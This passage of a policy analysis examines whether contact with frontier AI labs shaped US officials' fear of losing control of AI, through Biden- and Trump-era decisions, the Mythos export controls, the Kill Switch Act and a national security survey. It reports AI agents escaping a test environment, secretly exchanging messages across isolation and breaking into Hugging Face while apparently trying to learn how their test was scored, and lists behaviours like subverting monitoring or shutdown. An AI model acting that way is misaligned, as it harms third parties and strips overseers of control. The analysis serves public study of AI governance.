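If hosting frontier AI labs makes governments more afraid of losing control of AI, the officials and members of Congress who had the most contact with the labs should have written the most about loss of control. The records are only good enough for a rough comparison.

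| Who | Known contact with labs | Main fear on record |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and colleagues, 2021–22 | Mostly published research, in his account | China's use of advanced chips |
| Biden, Harris and their aides, 2023–24 | Repeated meetings with executives | Many harms, chiefly misuse; loss of control in a few clauses |
| Schumer's group | Nine forums with lab leaders and critics | Undecided about AGI and its risks |
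| Romney, Reed, Moran and King | Unclear | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| Representative Don Beyer | Unclear; studied machine learning at university | Human extinction |

The White House had a lot of contact with the labs and wrote rules that mentioned human control, which gives some support to the alarm view. Schumer's group probably had as much contact as anyone in Congress, and it asked for more study. Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, sounded more alarmed than any of the senators and named Hinton as his reason. Wasil and Durgin quote Beyer as saying that even a one-in-a-thousand chance is too large to ignore. If the danger would kill 8 billion people, that chance amounts to 8 million expected deaths, so he could reach his conclusion without thinking the danger is likely.

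Five rows can't establish a pattern, especially when contact is unknown in two of them. Wasil and Durgin also searched specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and say they did not try to be comprehensive, so their collection shows that some American politicians had these fears but not how many. A proper comparison would need members' meeting records, which Congress doesn't publish systematically, and their views from before 2023.

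### Letters, lobbying and a film

Biden's own worry came from more than one meeting. Fortune (2023) reported that his science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings, and that he questioned technology executives and civil society groups at several gatherings. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". With so many sources, there is no good way to separate the labs' influence from that of scientists, campaigners and the news.

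The public letters on AI risk may well have mattered. The summary of the May meeting did not mention self-replication, but the July promises did, and the statement on extinction risk came out between the two. However, Altman also testified to the Senate in that period, and he signed the statement as well. In the United States, the public warnings and the labs' warnings came largely from the same people.

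*Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, may have made the danger more vivid to Biden, but the danger had already been written into policy. Biden watched the film at Camp David, and Fortune (2023) wrote that it helped inspire the order, but added that the order had been months in the making and that Biden was alarmed before he saw the film. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, the film would have given him plenty to worry about. The timing also counts against a large effect. The companies made their promises, including the test for self-replication, nine days after the film premiered on 12 July 2023, which is too short a time to negotiate such a document from scratch.

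Lobbying is a more serious rival explanation. Altman asked Congress to license powerful models, and critics suspected that he wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors. Companies did get comfortable terms in 2023, with voluntary promises in July and then an executive order whose reporting rule probably applied to no model yet on sale. But the order also told agencies to address the risk of dominant firms using chips, computing power and data to disadvantage their rivals. Lobbying also doesn't easily explain why the Romney plan, under which the leading labs could have been refused a licence, ignored a danger that those labs had publicised.

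AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* is harsher, arguing that under both Biden and his successor the government acted as "chief enabler" of American AI companies in a race to AGI. Buchanan's account partly contradicts this. He says that officials imposed the export controls even though Nvidia, which designs most of the advanced chips used for AI, was unhappy about them. When the government was frightened enough, it was evidently able to take valuable business away from one of the country's largest companies.

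But Nvidia doesn't train the leading frontier models, and the controls held back the American labs' Chinese competitors. Fear of losing control of AI never led the administration to impose a comparable cost on a frontier lab. The reporting rule came closest, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that the next president rescinded the order on his first day, 20 January 2025.

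## The Trump administration and Congress since January 2025

The leading American labs remained in the United States after Donald Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, and many of their executives and investors had good relations with the new president. Yet officials became much less worried about AI. Worry returned among some officials in the spring of 2026, when they learned that Anthropic had built a model that was unusually good at hacking, but others who dealt with the same companies in the same months came to very different conclusions.

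Most of what the public knows about this split comes from what anonymous sources told reporters. Their accounts of private calls and meetings are less reliable than what officials said or signed in public, and some of them were probably trying to win the argument they were describing.

### Close to the firms and relaxed about the risk

Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion venture involving OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, in the same week he repealed Biden's order, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Oduro (2025) recalls in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that the heads of the big technology companies sat at the front of Trump's inauguration.

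Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he was there to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Critics had raised the same suspicion about Altman's licensing proposal in 2023. The suspicion is reasonable, but officials who apply it to every warning from a lab will learn very little from those warnings.

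In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). These are all forms of misuse. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that CAISI's main job was otherwise much the same, including voluntary testing agreements with companies. Britain had renamed its institute four months earlier, with a similar change of emphasis.

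The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, was mainly about removing rules, building data centres and exporting American technology. It also acknowledged that nobody understands the inner workings of frontier systems well, and it proposed research into interpreting and controlling them because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. This concern about reliability falls well short of a fear that humans could lose control of AI.

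Technology companies and their executives gave more than $300 million to Trump's 2024 campaign and an allied committee, MAGA Inc., according to *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans, Democrats* (August 2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in 2025. Trump also hired from the industry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became his AI adviser, and Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI.

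This fits the overconfidence view only loosely. Sacks and Krishnan already had an investor's view of AI when they joined the government. Loss of control was also a fairly speculative danger in 2025, so the administration was not necessarily ignoring good evidence when it paid little attention to it.

### Mythos reaches the White House

Anthropic's Mythos model can find weaknesses in software on its own. An unnamed official told Politico that officials knew about the model in February 2026 and were worried about critical infrastructure and national security by April, when Anthropic announced it (relayed in The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*). Anthropic decided the model was too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 40 organisations. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using it too, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump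 Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal report from May, carried by Mint and based on people familiar with the events. A White House briefing helped alarm Vance, who then held a call with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were also on the call. Vance told the executives that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants through cyberattacks that local governments were not equipped to handle.

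Bessent warned the heads of large banks about Mythos. He and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei in April, even though the administration was feuding with his company, Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Unnamed sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) say that Bessent's concern about the financial system won Wiles over and helped reopen communication with Anthropic.

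Five months after the event, a single anonymous senior official compared Mythos to a red flashing light that kept colleagues talking around the clock for days, according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) and other summaries of a second Wall Street Journal report.

Officials reportedly feared cyberattacks, not loss of control. Vance talked about attacks on hospitals and Bessent about attacks on banks, and neither is reported to have said that Mythos might escape Anthropic's control. Hegseth and his technology chief, Emil Michael, favoured more caution than most of their colleagues, but an official told Politico that they feared the technology would be "exploited for nefarious purposes" or reach China. Hegseth's quarrel with Anthropic was about whether the company or the military should decide how to use Anthropic's models,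 which is a separate question from how to control a more advanced system.

Even so, Mythos is probably the best American example of what the alarm view predicts. Officials heard about a new capability from a lab before the public did, and some of them became worried enough to act, including a vice president who had dismissed such worries a year earlier. The example's main weakness is timing, because the claim that officials knew in February comes from one unnamed official, and the reported scramble came in April, when Anthropic was publicly saying the model was dangerous.

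### The order that Trump dropped and then signed

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from racing China without guardrails. Within days CAISI had deleted the announcement at the White House's request. *'It feels like early COVID'*, Gold's CNN report based partly on unnamed sources, says the White House thought the announcement would conflict with a planned executive order. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings with other agencies.

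The planned order would have asked companies to let the government examine new models before release. Participation would have been voluntary, though an official told Politico that all the companies had agreed. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, annoyed supporters of light regulation by comparing the process to the approval of new drugs, which made it sound much stricter.

Trump withdrew the order in late May. VietTimes' *Hé lộ cuộc đấu đá AI trong Nhà Trắng*, which summarises the second Wall Street Journal report, says that Sacks called Trump at the last minute and persuaded him to drop it, which surprised Wiles and Bessent. Sacks had already left his full-time post and was advising from outside. He had said on his podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", and that he didn't think it was one as long as everybody used such tools to strengthen their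 defences.

Wiles and Bessent kept pressing, and on 2 June Trump signed another version. Companies could give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). According to The Cairo Review, the assessments are classified and the order rejects any licensing system. The sources disagree about how much Sacks achieved. VietTimes calls the signed order much narrower than the first draft, while The Cairo Review calls it only slightly modified. Both versions were voluntary, so Sacks's phone call probably changed less than the drama around it suggests.

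Sanger and Volz, two New York Times reporters, found the signed order full of loopholes. For example, it does not cover open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, even though a terrorist group could misuse them more easily than a model that its developer can switch off.

### When the government did stop a model

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. On 12 June Lutnick imposed export controls on Mythos and its public version, Fable, because the government believed users could bypass their safeguards. The Cairo Review notes that the government gave no evidence or specifics, and Anthropic said the problem was limited. The White House also asked OpenAI to release its most advanced model only to partners the government approved.

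Amazon had raised the concern, and Axios reports that it went to Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had reason to keep quiet about a flaw. It also develops competing models, which makes its motives less clear, but its warning was still a better kind of evidence than a lab's general warning about its own technology.

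The Commerce Department lifted the controls about two weeks later. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Government testers may therefore have reassured officials, perhaps with good reason, though only Anthropic's account of the testers' view is public.

Trump's administration imposed a heavier burden on a frontier lab than Biden's ever did, because it feared people would misuse the models. The administration usually prefers light regulation, so this suggests that officials will act firmly against a lab when they can picture the victims and the attacker.

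### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, with no human attacker involved. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI told the public the next day.

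METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic and Meta soon reported incidents of their own.

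OpenAI could still stop its agents and did, so none of this was loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. But it was much closer than anything officials had seen from Mythos in April. For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI did not know what its systems had done.

The first official response was mild. A White House official told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. Trump said he was looking at controls on AI. On 5 August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials and companies were discussing secret safety measures. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it.

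Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, blamed Trump's ties to the industry for the weak response. Bannon told Reuters that the companies were "too cozy" with staff at the White House and probably in the national security agencies. The government's different treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI seems to support them. In June, it forced Anthropic, which was on bad terms with the administration, to withdraw two models because of what hackers might do with them. A month later, agents from OpenAI, whose president was a large donor, broke into a company, and the government did not order OpenAI to do anything.

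Favouritism cannot be the whole explanation, because the government also imposed no controls on Anthropic after it disclosed at the end of July that its own models had hacked into three companies during tests. Officials may have decided that the June controls had been a mistake, or that these incidents were already over and the companies were dealing with them. They may also have found a model misbehaving in a test less frightening than a foreign hacker with a powerful tool. The government issued its only binding order of 2026 against a frontier model out of fear of misuse, and issued none in response to models breaking out on their own.

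Over the summer, some officials may have become afraid of losing control of AI. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times (*'It's going to be fine'*) in September that Bessent and the national cyber director's office were the most concerned about an "unchecked intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The source said most of the administration wanted to accelerate AI development. This is the most direct report of such a fear among Trump's senior officials, but it comes from one unnamed person outside the government, who may have wanted to present Bessent as an ally.

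The near-daily meetings of Wiles, Bessent and other senior aides are only weak evidence that the administration fears losing control of AI. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes the meetings as efforts to work out possible guardrails. But they began after the dispute over the executive order in May, so the later Hugging Face attack can't have prompted them. At the time, Bessent was reportedly worried about an AI-assisted cyberattack on American banks.

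### The Kill Switch Act

Congress responded more directly. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples include systems that subvert monitoring or shutdown, change their own safety restrictions, or gain access to their own weights without permission.

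This is much broader than Bengio and colleagues' definition, since the system doesn't have to be hard to stop. The bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Companies would have to be able to shut such systems down and report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. A company could appeal but would have to comply in the meantime or pay up to $20 million a day, which at the maximum would equal a year's AI revenue for the smallest company covered in 25 days.

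In 2024, four senators left loss of control out of their plan for extreme AI risks. Two years later, loss of control was one of the main triggers in a bipartisan bill. The Hugging Face attack probably won the bill attention and support, but it did not give the sponsors the idea. Reuters reported that the attack had prompted the bill, but the draft is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) also notes that the sponsors cited the attack later, as an example of the danger.

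*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) presents the sponsors' claim that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June export controls. The bill's text gives reason to doubt this. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were being tested when they escaped. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but the bill doesn't settle the point. The bill's emergency power also applies only after an incident, and in June there had been none, only a suspected way around Anthropic's safeguards.

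Lieu made a better case for the bill in an opinion article. He argued that in June Washington had to improvise with a trade instrument that offered no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely could still accept this argument, because it is about being prepared.

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, spoke to OpenAI employees after the company's disclosure. He said the incident showed why government agencies should test models securely. But he had already proposed mandatory NSA testing before the disclosure, so these conversations can at most have strengthened his view. Like Lieu, he seems to have seen the incident as confirming a worry he already had.

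Brad Carson, a former congressman who campaigns for AI safety, told CNN in August that "nobody" in Congress had seen AI regulation as an urgent priority six months earlier, and that a growing number now did. He runs a political group that Anthropic helps to fund, so he has an interest in saying that concern is growing, but the bills are evidence for his claim. Under another bipartisan proposal, the Frontier Act, independent government auditors would work inside the labs.

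Most members of Congress have much less access to unreleased models than the White House does, yet the clearest attempt to legislate against loss of control came from the House. This counts against a simple version of the alarm view and suggests that technical knowledge may matter more than access. Lieu mentions his computer science degree when he explains the bill, and Don Beyer, who was among the most alarmed members in 2023, had studied machine learning.

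### "I have concerns that if we don't win"

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned in a post that the labs were racing towards systems that could kill everyone. The post drew more than 150 million views. Within days Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and Amodei called for a global slowdown.

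When reporters asked Trump about human extinction, he told one that he had no concerns and that the United States would be "in a very bad position" if it did not win in AI. He told another, "We'll always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom."

This remark meets the stricter definition of overconfidence, which requires more than being unworried. Trump expressed certainty that people would always be able to stop AI systems, two months after a leading lab had taken a week to notice what its agents had done. The only reason he gave was an imaginary device. He was speaking casually, though, and may have meant to reassure the public. The remark is weaker evidence that closeness to the industry made him overconfident, because his stated reason for pressing ahead was China, and a president with no friends in the industry could have given the same reason.

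Sacks called Coxon's warning a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public" into accepting heavy regulation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new fears. Cairncross spoke at a conference that week about keeping AI away from adversaries but did not directly address rogue agents.

Some officials may have been more worried than they sounded. Michael Garcia, who had left a senior post at the government's cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He also said that technology executives called Trump to complain when they heard about possible new policies, and that the policies were then changed or dropped. Garcia gave his name, which makes his account more valuable than most, but he did not identify particular calls.

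The executives disagreed. VietTimes reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a regulator funded by the industry, and that Huang, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg each told Trump that the regulator would concentrate power in Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump rejected the proposal. That same month, Musk publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, so he may have both feared AI and distrusted his competitors.

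### Self-policing and a quieter testing centre

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities, set up internal teams, work with external auditors and create independent committees to check on those teams. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding. The companies face no legal penalty for breaking it. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

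The same day, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers who fear losing control of AI usually reserve that term for the systems that frighten them most, but Trump adopted it as a grander name for the whole industry.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) said the force would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

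The group met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By the end of the year, each company was to hire an external auditor and announce a process for making sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The board committees were to meet by the end of January 2027. The requirement to announce a process seems to be a response to the summer's break-ins, and it is the closest the administration has come to a policy on loss of control.

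Meanwhile, the government became less able to check such things itself. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but dropped him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. By August CAISI had stopped publishing its model evaluations. Members of Congress had praised CAISI's relationship with the leading labs in June, after the White House first reined it in, in the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Ted Budd's office.

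In November the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*) cited two anonymous former officials as saying that CAISI had been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre, which had by then been renamed again to include "Super Intelligence", had $10 million a year and still no permanent head.

Critics feared that political appointees might soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being nearer the president could bring it more money and influence. The British testers kept publishing after Burnham brought them closer to the centre of government, so outsiders could compare their conclusions with what the prime minister said. If CAISI's findings stay secret, outsiders will not be able to tell whether Trump rejected a warning or never received one.

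### Why officials with similar access disagreed

The table lists the main people in the dispute. Vance is listed on the worried side because of the April call, although his September remarks make that less certain.

| Who | Position | Reported reaction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance | Go-between for the White House and technology firms | Feared cyberattacks in April; praised cooperation over regulation in September | Unnamed sources for April; public remarks for September |
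| Bessent | Treasury secretary | Feared attacks on banks; possibly an intelligence explosion later | Unnamed sources, only one of them for the intelligence explosion |
| Wiles | White House chief of staff | Wanted the government to see models before release | Mostly unnamed sources |
| Sacks | Venture capitalist and former AI adviser | Denied that Mythos was an existential threat; had the May order stopped | Public remarks; unnamed sources for the phone call |
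| Trump | President | Dropped one order, signed another, denied any concern about extinction | Public acts and remarks |

These officials' duties explain much of what they feared. Bessent would have to deal with a banking crisis, so a model that can break into banks concerns him more directly than it does Sacks. Vance spoke about towns and hospitals, which politicians hear from. No department is responsible for AI systems that escape, which helps to explain why the officials feared cyberattacks so much more than loss of control. But duties don't explain everything. Cairncross had the most relevant job, yet Axios reports that Bessent's allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Cairncross thought that the Treasury was interfering.

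Money explains less than Bannon and Wyden suggest. Vance, Bessent and Wiles served the same president and depended on the same donors as the colleagues who disagreed with them. Vance had also worked in venture capital before he entered politics. The donors' interests also differed, if the companies really had agreed to the order that Sacks opposed. Financial ties probably influenced whose calls Trump took more than who was afraid.

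Sacks's beliefs seem to have changed least. He opposed regulation before Mythos, during the argument over it and after Coxon's resignation. That is consistent if he thinks labs issue warnings to get rules that suit them, whether or not the danger is real. In the earlier invented example, if the lab had a 0.6 probability of warning whether or not the danger was real, the official's estimate of the danger would stay at 5% however alarming the warning sounded. The Hugging Face attack is harder to dismiss in this way, because the victim reported it before OpenAI did.

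Vance's earlier views made him likely to dismiss Mythos too, so his alarm is some evidence that the briefing was persuasive. It is also the strongest sign in this case that information from a lab can overcome an official's scepticism. But his preferred remedy hardly changed. In April he asked the executives to work with the government, and in September he was still recommending cooperation.

The explanation that each person was shown different material is the hardest to test. Nobody has published the White House briefing, and there is no record of whether Trump saw the same material as Vance. The industry source quoted by the Los Angeles Times doubted that the president understood the technology, but a company that wants regulation might say that about anyone who opposes it. Sacks clearly knew what Mythos could do, so ignorance is a poor explanation in his case.

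The kind of evidence probably mattered more than the amount. Banks and software companies could check whether Mythos had found real flaws in their systems, then repair them. An official who worried about an intelligence explosion in April had mostly arguments and forecasts to rely on. The summer's break-ins were more concrete evidence, and the accord's clause on unexpected access suggests that officials noticed. But officials asked the companies to guard against a repeat of those incidents, and left them to judge whether more capable models could still be controlled.

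Officials' duties and the evidence they saw explain fairly well who became afraid and of what, but they don't explain the policy, which depended mainly on Trump. After months of meetings, Wiles and Bessent had a draft order that, according to one official, every company had accepted, but Sacks appears to have stopped it with a phone call. An official in a host country can learn a great deal from the labs and still lose the argument to someone who knows the industry just as well and has the president's trust.

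## What 111 US national security professionals said about losing control

Public statements may understate how afraid American officials are, since some reportedly feared getting ahead of the president. A confidential survey partly avoids this problem. In the spring and summer of 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked 111 people with national security expertise how likely AI was to end up outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%.

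This is the closest thing to a measurement of how much officials in a host country fear losing control of AI. It covers only one country at one time, so it can't show whether contact with the labs made anyone more or less afraid.

### Who answered

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that IST sent 350 survey invitations through its professional networks and people whom earlier respondents suggested. Between 30 April and 15 July, 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in an interview. The survey had more than 70 questions, took 30 to 50 minutes and paid $150.

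Of the 111, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and congressional staff. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked at the Defense Department and 33% in the president's executive office. Only 9%, or about nine people, had worked at the Commerce Department, where the government's model testers work. Some of those nine may have worked on export controls, which Commerce also runs, so the survey probably reached very few people who had tested a frontier model for the government.

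About 93% of respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is an important policy issue.

The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, had called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. It would presumably welcome alarming results. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in surveys of this kind, advised on the questions, and two of its staff co-wrote the report. The choice of whom to invite is probably a bigger problem than the sponsor.

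### One chance in three of what?

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) does not appear to have published the exact wording of its question about control. In the report, respondents estimate the probability that "AI operates outside human control within ten years". IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes the scenario as "AI operating beyond human control with no way to regain it". If the question included "with no way to regain it", it was close to Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control. Otherwise, a respondent could have counted an AI agent that breaks out of a test for a few days before its developer stops it.

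| What IST asked about | Number who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Up to 111 | Median 33%; middle half of answers from 15% to 75%; 87% of answers at 10% or more |
| Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people by 2050 | Up to 111 | 26% of respondents chose 10% or more |
| Whether that probability is at or above the level they would accept | 56 | 61% put it at or above |
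| Whether operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its scope in cyberspace | 42 | None highly confident; 28% somewhat confident; 48% said it depends on implementation; 26% not confident or thought it may be impossible |

The median does not show how deeply respondents were split. Their answers clustered towards both ends of the scale, with a quarter putting the probability at 15% or less and another quarter at 75% or more. If two people had started from the same estimate, the evidence that took one to 75% would have to favour the danger 17 times as strongly as the evidence that took the other to 15%. Respondents may really have disagreed that much, but it seems at least as likely that they were imagining different events.

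Answers to the catastrophe question suggest that many respondents were thinking of a survivable loss of control. According to the press release, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050, so the median was below 5%. Even if every such catastrophe began with a loss of control, fewer than about one in six losses of control would end in catastrophe. Comparing medians is rough, but the gap is large, and the catastrophe question covered a much longer period.

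The respondents' timelines support the same conclusion. The median forecast was 2032 for AI as capable as humans in all domains and 2038 for superintelligence, about two years after the ten-year window ends. Twenty respondents thought AI would never reach superintelligence. Some described loss of control as a slow erosion of oversight, and one worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI". That fear is reasonable, but an official who has it may want better staff training rather than a pause in AI development.

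IST's publicity oversimplified the result. The press release said that 33% "expected" loss of control, which presents the median probability as a share of respondents. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, as saying that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, but someone who gives it a 33% chance thinks it probably won't. The headline *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) was closer to the data.

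The 87% figure can't be taken as the share of the whole profession, because most of the 350 people invited did not respond. If all 111 respondents answered the question, about 97 of them put the probability at 10% or more. That would be 28% of everyone invited if none of the non-respondents agreed, and 62% if half of them did. Still, a substantial number of experienced national security professionals take the danger seriously.

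### How much risk they would accept

The 61% result has drawn attention because it seems to show that most respondents think the country is already taking too much risk. IST also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI, and named this idea after Compton's supposed threshold for the atomic bomb. About 35% of respondents would accept a risk below 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

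Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both this question and the one about catastrophe. Of these, about 25 put the risk in a higher range than they would accept, nine put it in the same range and 22 put it lower. So fewer than half definitely thought the risk was too high. The 61% combines the first two groups, and those 34 people are just under a third of the full sample.

The question also covered any catastrophe caused by AI, which could include a pandemic that terrorists engineered with a chatbot's help. We therefore can't infer from the result how much risk of losing control the respondents would tolerate.

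### Adversaries still came first

When respondents ranked the top three AI threats to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. The item closest to loss of control, humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, tied for third with security flaws in AI systems, at 39% each.

A person can coherently give loss of control a one-in-three chance and still rank misuse higher, because misuse is already happening, has identifiable culprits, and is closer to the work most of these respondents do. The survey also opened a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, when officials in Washington were worried about hackers. The ranking therefore fits what Bessent and Vance reportedly said that spring, and it suggests that their priorities were common among national security professionals.

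A high estimate of the danger also did not lead to a strong preference for slowing down. About 32% of respondents favoured safety over speed, 29% favoured speed and 38% wanted a balance. They agreed more about what to build. Only 10% would prioritise highly autonomous, general-purpose systems, which are roughly what the frontier labs are trying to make. As in Britain, officials can be quite afraid of losing control and still not want to give up much to prevent it.

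### Dependence on the labs

IST also asked an open question about the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Many respondents said the government lacked the technical expertise to judge AI for itself and so depended on the companies. One complained of "no independent capacity for evaluation". Another thought the gap let companies shape policy for profit. Cybersecurity Dive summarised this as a fear of regulatory capture.

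These answers support an important part of the overconfidence view, because they come from people who have long worked in the government that hosts most frontier labs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that without its own benchmarks, the government must take claims about capabilities "on faith rather than measurement". NASA's senior managers were in much the same position before the Challenger disaster.

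But respondents mostly accused the companies of exaggerating what AI can do. One said that firms claim "everything is possible" while their models "fail drastically" in national security work. An official who believes such claims might well become more afraid of losing control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote no comments about a company talking an official out of that fear, so the survey doesn't show whether depending on the labs more often makes officials too afraid or not afraid enough.

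Other comments support the alarm view. Several respondents thought that most of their colleagues had not noticed how fast AI was improving, and were only now starting conversations that specialists had held years earlier. If that is accurate, the people who know the technology best are more worried than the rest of the government. But this is the specialists' opinion of everyone else, and they may know the technology without knowing the labs. One respondent disagreed, saying that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and were holding back innovation.

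The report doesn't give the number of people who raised the problem of capture. Its researchers used language models to help find themes in the comments, then checked the results by reading the responses themselves. The themes are therefore probably real, but their relative importance is hard to judge.

### The comparison that is missing

The published results don't show how much contact each respondent had with frontier labs, so we can't test the two views by comparing the answers of respondents with more and less contact. IST did ask about technical knowledge, use of AI tools and past employers, but it published no breakdown of answers to the control question by any of these.

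The existing data could support a few comparisons. Comparing people who had and had not worked on AI policy would be nearly useless, because only about eight had not. Roughly 45 former Defense Department staff could be compared with 52 other former officials, but even in a random sample of that size, the two groups would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. IST has invited outside researchers to analyse the data further.

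A better study would survey officials before their first briefing from a lab and again some months later, along with similar officials who had no briefing. It would also include a country without a frontier lab. Every respondent to IST's survey was based in the United States, so the median of 33% might be higher or lower than it would be across governments in general.

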